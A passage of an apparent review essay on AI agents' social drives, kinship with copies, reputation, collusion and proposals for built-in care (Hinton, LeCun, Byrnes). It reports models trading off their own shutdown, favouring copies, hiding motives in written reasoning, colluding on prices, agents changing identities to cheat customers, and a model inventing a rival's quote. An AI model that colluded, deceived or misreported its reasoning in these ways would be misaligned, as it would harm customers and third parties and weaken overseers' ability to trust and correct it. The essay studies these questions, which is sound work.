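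| What the model learned that it is | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves replacement by an identical copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated system | Approves making an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No extra training** | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| **Its parameters** | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| **Its family of models** | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| **Its goal** | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
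| **Its preferences** | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| **This one running process** | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Models that identified with something a copy could share usually accepted being replaced by a copy. They were also about three times as likely as untrained models to approve an extra copy, even though the copy would not improve the work. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and tested it with multiple-choice questions, but the results suggest that developers can change which agents a model favours just by telling it what it is.

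### Why copies are not quite relatives

A language model that helps its copy does not produce more copies, because developers and customers decide which models run. Hamilton's rule therefore doesn't favour cooperation between two agents with the same parameters, even though they resemble genetically identical animals. Training could still make models tend to help their copies if developers rewarded each copy for the success of the whole group, much as selection did with the cloned robots that Waibel and colleagues bred.

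Relatedness is also a poor guide to how a retrained model will behave, because a short round of training may make a generous agent selfish while changing its parameters only slightly.

Copying also weakens reciprocity. An agent that stops running when its task ends never receives a favour in return. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) points out that cooperation through repeated dealings may be harder to establish if agents do not care about the reputation of their continuations. Agents may also escape a bad reputation by changing their names. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can cheat its customers once and then start again, either under a new identity or with a damaged reputation.

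Suppose that an agent with a good reputation earns $10 a week and a newcomer earns $4. The established agent can steal $30 from its customers, abandon its name and register another. If it needs *k* weeks to rebuild its reputation, it loses 6*k* dollars in earnings, so stealing pays when

6*k* < 30, or *k* < 5

A $20 deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals would lower this limit to less than two weeks. Gatta and colleagues warn that deposits also make honest work more expensive. An agent with a better reputation is not always safer, because customers trust it with more money that it could steal.

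*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of a public registry of AI agents, found that most registered identities were placeholders rather than working agents. It also found widespread use of multiple identities to manipulate reputations.

Copies do have one advantage as partners, because each can predict what the other will do. In theory, this can support cooperation even if neither agent cares about the other, just as readable programs can.

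### Paying to keep another agent running

Perrault and Wilder tested whether language models favour agents like themselves, and why. They told each model that it was one of many agents on a platform. Each agent had a balance of credits, worth about a dollar each, and paid 10 credits per round for computing power. The platform would permanently shut down any agent whose balance fell below zero. The model then chose between two packages that affected both itself and another agent.

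| What was at stake | Option better for the model | Option better for the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Credits** | A varying number of credits for the model | 40 credits for the other agent |
| **The model's survival** | 1 credit for the model, which keeps running | 10,000 credits for the other agent, while the model shuts down |
| **The other agent's survival** | 100 credits for the model, while the other agent shuts down | 1 credit for the other agent, which keeps running |
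| **Type of work** | More of the work the model prefers | More of that work for the other agent |

The first choice measured how much a model valued the other agent's credits. If it was equally likely to choose 10 credits for itself or 40 for the other agent, it valued the other agent's credits a quarter as much as its own. In the last choice, both agents earned the same amount whatever the model decided. Earlier trials had shown which work each model preferred. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would give up credits to label data rather than tutor, while Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a mixture.

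The researchers described the other agent in seven ways. In two, they called it the model's own "continuation" or a "fork" of it, with the same parameters and the same context (the text the model had processed so far). In the third, it had the same parameters but a different history, and in the fourth, both were different. In the last three, it had different parameters but similar goals, similar abilities or a habit of spending spare resources on video games.

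There were also three settings. In the basic one, the other agent would never learn the model's choice. In another, all choices were public and visible to future partners. In the third, the researchers told the model that it was in an evaluation used for training, and that its score was the average number of credits it earned over many simulations.

Making choices public changes what a model can expect in return but not who the other agent is. If a model becomes more generous in public, at least some of its cooperation is instrumental. Comparing a continuation with a fork changes who the other agent is but not the expected return, so a model that treats them differently must value one more for its own sake. If it treats them alike, we cannot tell why from this comparison.

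Giving away preferred work is better evidence of concern for another agent than giving away credits. A model might give credits to an agent with similar goals because that agent would spend them in ways that advance the model's own goals. Giving away preferred work does less to advance those goals.

### What the three models chose

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or an agent with similar goals as much as its own, and valued other agents' credits less. It usually accepted being shut down so that its continuation could have 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. It gave preferred work to a continuation about half the time, more often than to any other agent.

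Perrault and Wilder interpret this as concern for agents that the model considers close to itself. However, GPT-5.6 Sol may have taken "continuation" to mean its own future, in which case shutting down the present copy would not be much of a sacrifice. The experiment rules out the possibility that the difference arose because the model expected a favour, but it cannot show whether the model cared about another agent or regarded that agent as itself.

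When choices were public, GPT-5.6 Sol gave other agents more credits and more preferred work, but it did not become more generous in choices about survival. Some of its cooperation was therefore instrumental. When told that its score was its average credits, it became much more selfish, even towards copies of itself. It showed no sign of reasoning that copies facing the same choice would choose as it did, and that all would earn more by cooperating.

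GLM 5.3 behaved similarly, but it was somewhat willing to keep every kind of partner running. It did this at about the same rate whether or not its choices were public, which suggests some concern for others. When its choices were public, it also gave more credits and preferred work to agents unlike itself, which suggests concern for its reputation. Like GPT-5.6 Sol, it cooperated less with everyone when it thought it was being scored on credits.

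Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to nearly every agent, whether or not that agent was a copy. It valued others' credits as much as its own, accepted being shut down to keep others running, and nearly always gave up work it preferred. But it was more willing to let an agent that played video games shut down. Making its choices public had little effect, so its generosity does not seem to depend on reputation.

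Fable 5.1 began to favour its copies when told about the scoring. It then valued credits for a continuation or a fork more than credits for other agents, and became more willing to let a copy shut down if that earned credits. These choices would maximise the total earned by copies that all chose the same way. An agent can therefore favour its copies as part of a calculation, without a lasting attachment to them.

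The models' written reasoning did not always reveal these motives. GLM 5.3 treated the agent that played video games differently when assigning work, but its reasoning did not clearly give the games as the reason. In several cases, GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries left out much of the effect of reputation. A researcher who relied only on what the models wrote would have missed these differences.

Perrault and Wilder caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. Describing the task or the agent's role differently could change behaviour dramatically, and the platform was obviously artificial. In the basic setting, 19% of GLM 5.3's answers mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation, compared with 4% of Fable 5.1's. The true rates of awareness are probably higher, since answers often didn't mention the evaluation even when the prompt had disclosed it. The experiment provides stronger evidence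 that these three models cooperate for different reasons than it does about how any of them would act with real money.

### A preference for AI-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI sellers have an advantage when the agent choosing between sellers can read what they write but may not know who they are. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write alternatives. The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

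Models might prefer AI-written descriptions because they are better. To test this, Laurito and colleagues asked 13 research assistants to make the same kinds of choices without knowing who had written each description. If the AI-written descriptions were better, people should choose them about as often as models do.

| Item and author of the AI text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
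| **Products, GPT-4** | 36% | 89% |
| **Products, GPT-3.5** | 29% | 66% |
| **Papers, GPT-4** | 61% | 78% |
| **Papers, GPT-3.5** | 49% | 60% |
| **Films, GPT-4** | 58% | 70% |
| **Films, GPT-3.5** | 57% | 56% |

The evidence of bias is strongest for products, where people preferred the human-written descriptions and models chose the AI-written ones more often. Quality could explain more of the result for papers and films, since people also tended to prefer GPT-4's versions. But only six people judged each kind of item, and they may have missed qualities that affected the models' choices. The film summaries may also have differed in content, because the models wrote them from just the title and year. All five models are now old, and the bias may be weaker or stronger in newer ones.

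*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether models prefer AI-written text in general or only their own. After allowing for how appealing each writer was and how much each judge liked AI-written text, models favoured their own text by an average of 1.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such preference. The reanalysis could probably have detected a preference of five points, but not one of three or less. The models seem to favour the same style of writing, so a human seller could benefit by having a model write the advertisement.

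Models can still favour their own name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match the names of AI systems with positive and negative words. When GPT-4o had no information about which model it was, it showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini. It favoured GPT in 94% of its answers when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT, but in only 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. The model's parameters were the same in each case, so the difference came from the identity it had been given.

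The same instruction affected GPT-4o's ratings of job candidates. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave a candidate who praised GPT 5.17 points out of 7 and one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. These differences are small, but they could decide a close contest. A seller's agent might also exploit this bias by claiming to be the same model as the buyer's agent, much as a free-rider can wear a group's marker.

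### Cooperation at other people's expense

Agents that cooperate can harm everyone else. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents worked together against their developer's intentions, and the reason is still disputed. Researchers have spent longer studying pricing software, a more ordinary case.

Suppose that two shops sell the same item, which costs them $1, to 100 customers. Customers buy from the cheaper shop and divide equally if the prices match. If both shops charge $4, each earns 50 × $3 = $150 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $3 earns 100 × $2 = $200 that day. If the other shop responds and both prices fall to $2, each then earns only $50 a day. When the chance of another day is *w*, keeping the price at $4 is at least as profitable as cutting it if

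150/(1 − *w*) ≥ 200 + 50*w*/(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 1/3

The same calculation supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but here it means customers spend $400 a day instead of $200.

In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that Q-learning programs can discover this kind of cooperation. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price in repeated simulated markets, without needing to communicate. How stable the high prices are depends on timing and on what the programs can observe, according to *Institutional AI* (2026). The programs had no social drive, and they kept prices high because it earned them more.

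There is similar evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports a study of German petrol stations in areas with two competing stations. Profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests that the increase came from how the programs responded to each other, not just from better pricing by each station.

Language models can also keep prices high, and may learn to do so faster than earlier programs, according to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026). But this is harder when one agent is less patient than the other. In the example above, a shop that gives the next day a weight of 0.2 expects 187.5 from keeping its price at $4 and 212.5 from cutting it, so it cuts the price however patient its competitor is. Markets with different agents may therefore be safer for customers than markets where every seller uses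 the same agent.

The law may not prevent such cooperation. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that competition law generally requires an agreement, and it is unclear who should be liable if no person intended to raise prices.

A social drive could make the problem worse. If a shop values its competitor's profit more than a third as much as its own, it will keep its price at $4 even on the last day, because cutting the price would gain it $50 but cost the competitor $150. If it gives the same weight to the $100 that customers would save, it will cut the price unless it values others' gains and losses at least as much as its own. Whether a drive to cooperate benefits the public therefore depends on whose interests it includes.

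## Should social drives be built in on purpose, and how?

A designer who builds in a social drive has to choose whom the agent will care about. Most researchers who propose building in such a drive choose people in general. They are thinking mainly of future systems far more intelligent than any person, which nobody could force to cooperate.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in August 2025 that developers give AI systems "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He argued that surviving and gaining control help an agent achieve almost any goal, and that people could not keep such an agent obedient once it was much more intelligent than they are.

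Hinton told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that a baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a much less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He said that evolution built a lot into the mother to make this work. She cannot bear the sound of crying, hormones reward her for looking after the baby, and she cares about the baby itself. A designer who copied only the aversion to crying might get a machine that silenced the baby without caring for it.

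Hinton also expects the drive to last, because a system that could delete its concern for people from its own code would foresee the harm to them and so would not want to. In October 2026 he compared such a system to a mother who would like to sleep while her baby cries but would not want to lose her instincts, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). This is a good reason to expect an agent to keep its values, but a system with a mistaken idea of what is good for people would have the same reason to keep that idea.

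In 2025 he said it was not clear to him how to produce such instincts technically, according to News-Press NOW. In 2026 he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far", BetaKit reports. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* objected that maternal attachment is often learned rather than innate. If so, designers would have to reproduce something like the experience of raising a child as well as the instinct.

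### LeCun's hard-wired objectives

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun wants systems that can act only to achieve specific goals, within guardrails built into their architecture. These guardrails would include empathy, subservience to humans and many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He considers them equivalent to animals' instincts and drives. In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) had attributed human and animal behaviour to built-in objectives.

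In outline, such a system would predict the results of several plans, reject any that broke a guardrail, and choose the remaining plan that best served its task. For example, a robot might have a quick route through a kitchen that passes within reach of a child and a slower one that doesn't. If a guardrail forbids going that close to a child, the robot takes the slower route, however urgent the task.

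LeCun names the drives he wants but doesn't show how a machine could compute them. A robot's sensors can measure its distance from a child, but not empathy. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related objection in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that LeCun's design might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard problem in the module that holds the built-in drives.

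LeCun and Hinton also disagree about who should be in charge, since LeCun would make AI subservient to people and Hinton thinks that will fail. According to Futurism, LeCun had earlier pointed out that political and business leaders often direct people more intelligent than themselves. This is a fair answer to Hinton's claim that babies are the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. But a leader's staff are not vastly more capable than the leader, and they depend on the same laws and salaries as everyone else.

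### Byrnes and the brain's reward

Byrnes wants to find out how the brain produces social instincts before copying any of them. In *Social drives 1*, he describes innate drives as the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) lists four social rewards.

| Reward | What triggers it | What it leads people to want |
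|---|---|---|
| **Sympathy** | Thinking that a friend feels pleasure | Friends to be happy |
| **Approval** | A friend thinking well of oneself | Respect, and to live up to social norms |
| **Schadenfreude** | An enemy's suffering | Enemies to suffer |
| **Provocation** | An enemy's displeasure with oneself | To pick fights |

He would leave out schadenfreude and provocation. Sympathy alone would also be dangerous, because a powerful system driven only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. In people, the drive for approval counters this by making them proud of respecting what others want.

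To build these rewards, designers would need a system with concepts of human emotions. The system could learn these concepts from videos, but the designers would then have to find and label them for use in the reward. The system would also have to apply the concepts whenever it thought about a person, which might require face and speech detectors. Thinking that someone was pleased would then have to produce reward. Videos could trigger the sympathy reward, but the approval reward would require conversations in which people reacted to the system itself.

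A system that wants approval may learn to seem honest, because that is easier than being honest. Byrnes therefore hopes to build pride in honesty from other likes and dislikes. Someone who loves wine tends to admire connoisseurs, and then to take pride in becoming one. Similarly, a system that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding might come to admire people who explain things truthfully, and then take pride in explaining things truthfully itself. Such a system would advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI, even when they disliked the advice, but would leave the decisions to them.

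Byrnes's plan is for a hypothetical system that learns the way the brain does, so it does not apply directly to language models. He says of the plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he thinks the alternatives he has considered are even worse.

### Writing a character down

Developers of language models can start by describing in ordinary words the character they want a model to have. Anthropic did this for its Claude models in a constitution published in January 2026. The character it describes includes care for the people Claude deals with and a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies. The document mostly gives reasons and leaves room for judgement, but it also contains a few absolute prohibitions. Claude helps produce training examples from the document and rank possible answers by how well they fit it.

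A written description of the character a developer wants a model to have is much easier for outsiders to inspect and criticise than the comparisons and rewards that shape most models. But training may produce something other than what the developer wants. Claude models cooperated in last rounds more than other models did, which fits the document Anthropic published. Yet Fable 5, which Anthropic released months after that document, invented a rival's quote when running a simulated shop.

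Anthropic plans for this kind of failure by asking Claude, for now, to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its other ethical values. If training has given the model a faulty conscience, people can still correct it. Hinton's proposal has no such safeguard, because he expects people to lose the ability to overrule the system.

### Caring about the wrong thing

A drive has to rely on some sign to identify its target, and that sign can be misleading, as when herring gulls accept strange chicks. LeCun notes that parental instincts also lead people to nurture helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat. This gives some hope that a drive can extend to beings very unlike its original target, but it also shows how imprecise the evolved drive is.

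Byrnes worries that an AI system might care as little about people as most people care about bacteria, or care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources people needed. He replies that designers can train detectors to respond specifically to people, and that they can choose whose approval the system wants, which parents cannot do for their teenagers.

That reply covers whom the system cares about, but the system could still be wrong about what is good for them. Designers might keep correcting it with new examples of good and bad conduct. According to Byrnes, these examples will eventually fail to match what the designers meant, because new technology creates situations in which an action can be labeled good without being good. If the designers stop correcting the system, its values stay tied to an old understanding of the world while it learns new things. For example, a system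 taught never to deceive people might later discover a form of influence that nobody had thought of. It may not count this as deception if the designers have stopped correcting it, but if they continue, it may learn to influence the people who supply the labels.

Byrnes has no solution to this dilemma, which also applies to written characters because someone has to decide what the words mean in new cases. The dilemma is a strong reason to keep human oversight for as long as people can exercise it, and to test drives in narrow tasks where mistakes can be reversed.

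### Exploiting a kind agent

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's ability to predict its partner from its concern for that partner. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each weighed its partner's points against its own. With this game's payoffs, an agent that gives both equal weight prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner can exploit it in every round.

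The simulations showed the same pattern, although the agents chose partly at random. Agents with strong concern for each other kept cooperating, but when one cared much more than the other, the more selfish agent exploited the more caring one. Better prediction did not make a selfish agent cooperate.

Conditional drives, such as an aversion to being ahead, protect an agent against exploitation. But they also make its kindness depend on how others behave, so they don't suit an agent meant to care for people who cannot return that care. Hinton wants some exploitation to be possible, in the way that a crying baby controls its mother. A system far more powerful than people could also give more than it received without serious harm to itself.

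The greater danger is that one person will exploit the agent's kindness to harm another. Suppose someone pretends to be desperate and asks for help that would gain him 2 points but make a stranger lose 5. An agent that cares only about the person asking will help, while one that gives both people equal weight will refuse if it can foresee the harm. An agent can therefore be generous with its own resources and still be hard to use against others, but it must care about people outside the conversation and be suspicious enough to check claims of need.

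### Competition and further training

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will tend to favour selfish AI systems. He calls conduct selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system has a selfish motive. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones and that some kinds spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions when companies copy and adapt the most successful ones.

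Suppose 1% of the agents in a market are ruthless and earn $12 per deal, while considerate ones earn $10. If each kind spreads in proportion to its earnings, the ratio of ruthless to considerate agents grows by a fifth each round, and ruthless agents become the majority after 26 rounds. This can happen without any agent changing its mind, so it isn't prevented by Hinton's argument that a caring system would not want to remove its own care. Customers can switch to another system, and developers can retrain the one they have. In experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning has already made small language models greedier.

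But selection favours whatever people reward. If each ruthless deal caused $10 of damage on average, and the agent's owner had to pay for it whenever someone discovered it, ruthless agents would earn less than considerate ones once the chance of discovery exceeded one in five. Breeders have made dogs friendlier by choosing which ones to breed, and developers could likewise choose models based on their conduct. Hendrycks recommends designing agents' motives carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He warns about what happens without such efforts, but doesn't estimate how strong the selection pressure will be.

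In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) tried to build care that survives further learning. In a small simulated world, a "child" network earns rewards from its own task while people sometimes ask it for water, which may be poisoned. A "mother" network judges the child's proposed actions, but only during training. The child learns to score each action by the harm it would cause, including later harm that the action would make unavoidable.

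The score acts as a veto. If any action scores at least 1/2, the child may choose only among actions that do. Otherwise, it must choose an action with the highest score. Suppose the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left to serve someone. Handing over the water scores 0. Carrying on with its task does no immediate harm but scores only 0.2, because it leaves too little time to replace the water and serve it. Replacing the water scores 1, so the child must do that.

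A veto on harm has an advantage over a penalty because it holds no matter how many points the agent could gain. An agent that loses 10 points for harming someone will still do it when the harm earns more than 10 points on its own task. Balogh also let the network keep learning, but accepted a change only if the network could still make the required judgements with a safety margin. Protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

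Balogh's work is a proof of concept under favorable conditions. He supplied the definition of harm and a description that reduced every situation to 27 types. Nobody knows how to supply either for the real world. He also has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep the mechanism, and a competitor could leave it out.

### People with nothing to give back

Reciprocity asks for a return, while care does not. The difference matters most for people who have little to offer an AI system. Suppose that helping someone takes 1 point from the agent and gives that person 2. The person has a 0.9 chance of being able to return the favour later, and the return is worth *r* points to the agent. If the agent gives the person's gain a weight *λ*, it helps when

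0.9*r* + 2*λ* > 1

| What the person can give back (*r*) | Weight the agent must give the person's gain |
|---|---|
| **2 points** | None |
| **1 point** | More than 0.05 |
| **0.5 points** | More than 0.275 |
| **Nothing** | More than 0.5 |

An agent that only reciprocates would help only the people in the table who can give back 2 points. With a trace of care, it would also help those who can give back 1 point, but still abandon anyone with less to offer. Children, very ill people and people without money could be in this position long before AI systems surpassed everyone. Hendrycks fears that all of humanity will eventually be in it, because the mechanisms that sustain cooperation among animals give AI systems little reason to help people they no longer need. Hinton's comparison to a mother directly answers this fear, since he stresses that mothers want the best even for a disabled child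 who will never be as capable as they are.

Some drives that look like care may actually be reciprocity. Byrnes describes himself as unusually honest, but notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. A system powerful enough never to be caught might lack this restraint. But he says he worries about being caught even when the other person would not mind the lie, and does not mind annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being. People also try to live up to the standards of fictional characters, who cannot reward or punish them.

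He concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if designers set them up correctly. But power often corrupts people, even though they have social drives. A useful test would be to give an agent increasing power over a partner that could not retaliate or complain, and measure whether the agent treated the partner worse as its power grew.

### Rules that work whatever the motive

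Institutions can make cooperation worthwhile without anyone knowing what an agent wants. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Allan Dafoe and colleagues, 2020) lists institutions among the things agents need to cooperate, along with understanding, communication and the ability to make commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Good intentions alone do not prevent these failures, since agents that are kind to each other may still misunderstand one another or collude against customers.

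For today's agents, monitoring and liability have a practical advantage over built-in drives, because a regulator can check whether a company's agent lied to a supplier more easily than whether it values honesty. Making the owner pay for the damage also gives developers a reason to build honest agents, and it keeps those agents from losing customers to dishonest ones. A built-in drive for honesty then prevents some of the lies that inspectors would miss.

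A rule protects people only while someone can enforce it, and a strong enough agent has little to fear from a weak partner's threats. One proposal is to pay AI systems to cooperate and to make them very averse to risk. Suppose a system values *x* dollars at 1 − *e*^(−*x*/100), so that no amount is worth more than 1 to it. A guaranteed $500 is worth 0.993. The system would prefer that to trying to seize a trillion dollars, unless the attempt had more than a 99.3% chance of success. A system that valued every dollar equally would want $10 billion to give up even a 1% chance at the trillion.

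In the comments on his post, Byrnes replies that these offers stop working once a system can act freely and take what it wants without risk. He adds that payment cannot ensure good advice about preventing a catastrophe if nobody can tell whether the advice was good until it is too late. The commenter defending the proposal answers that systems could do valuable work before they could rebel safely. Both can be right because they describe different periods, and payment seems most useful before rebellion becomes safe.

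### Agents that only serve

Designers could instead build agents that carry out their owners' wishes and have no social motives of their own. Such an agent has no drive to be kind that people would need to restrain, and people can change its instructions when they turn out to be wrong. But designers still have to make it want to serve, which is a smaller version of the same problem. According to Byrnes, an assistant that seeks immediate approval will flatter its owner, and one that seeks eventual approval may manipulate the owner into giving it. He considers limiting the assistant to tasks whose results people can check. That is a good solution for writing a program or comparing prices, but not for advice whose quality takes years to show.

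Perfect service to an owner also does not protect third parties. An agent that runs a shop for its owner has the same reason to invent a rival quote as one that wants money for itself, and a loyal agent will help a cruel owner as readily as a kind one. Third parties would depend on laws that hold owners responsible for what their agents do. Investigators would often need the agent's records to enforce those laws, and an agent that cared only about its owner would have a reason to falsify them.
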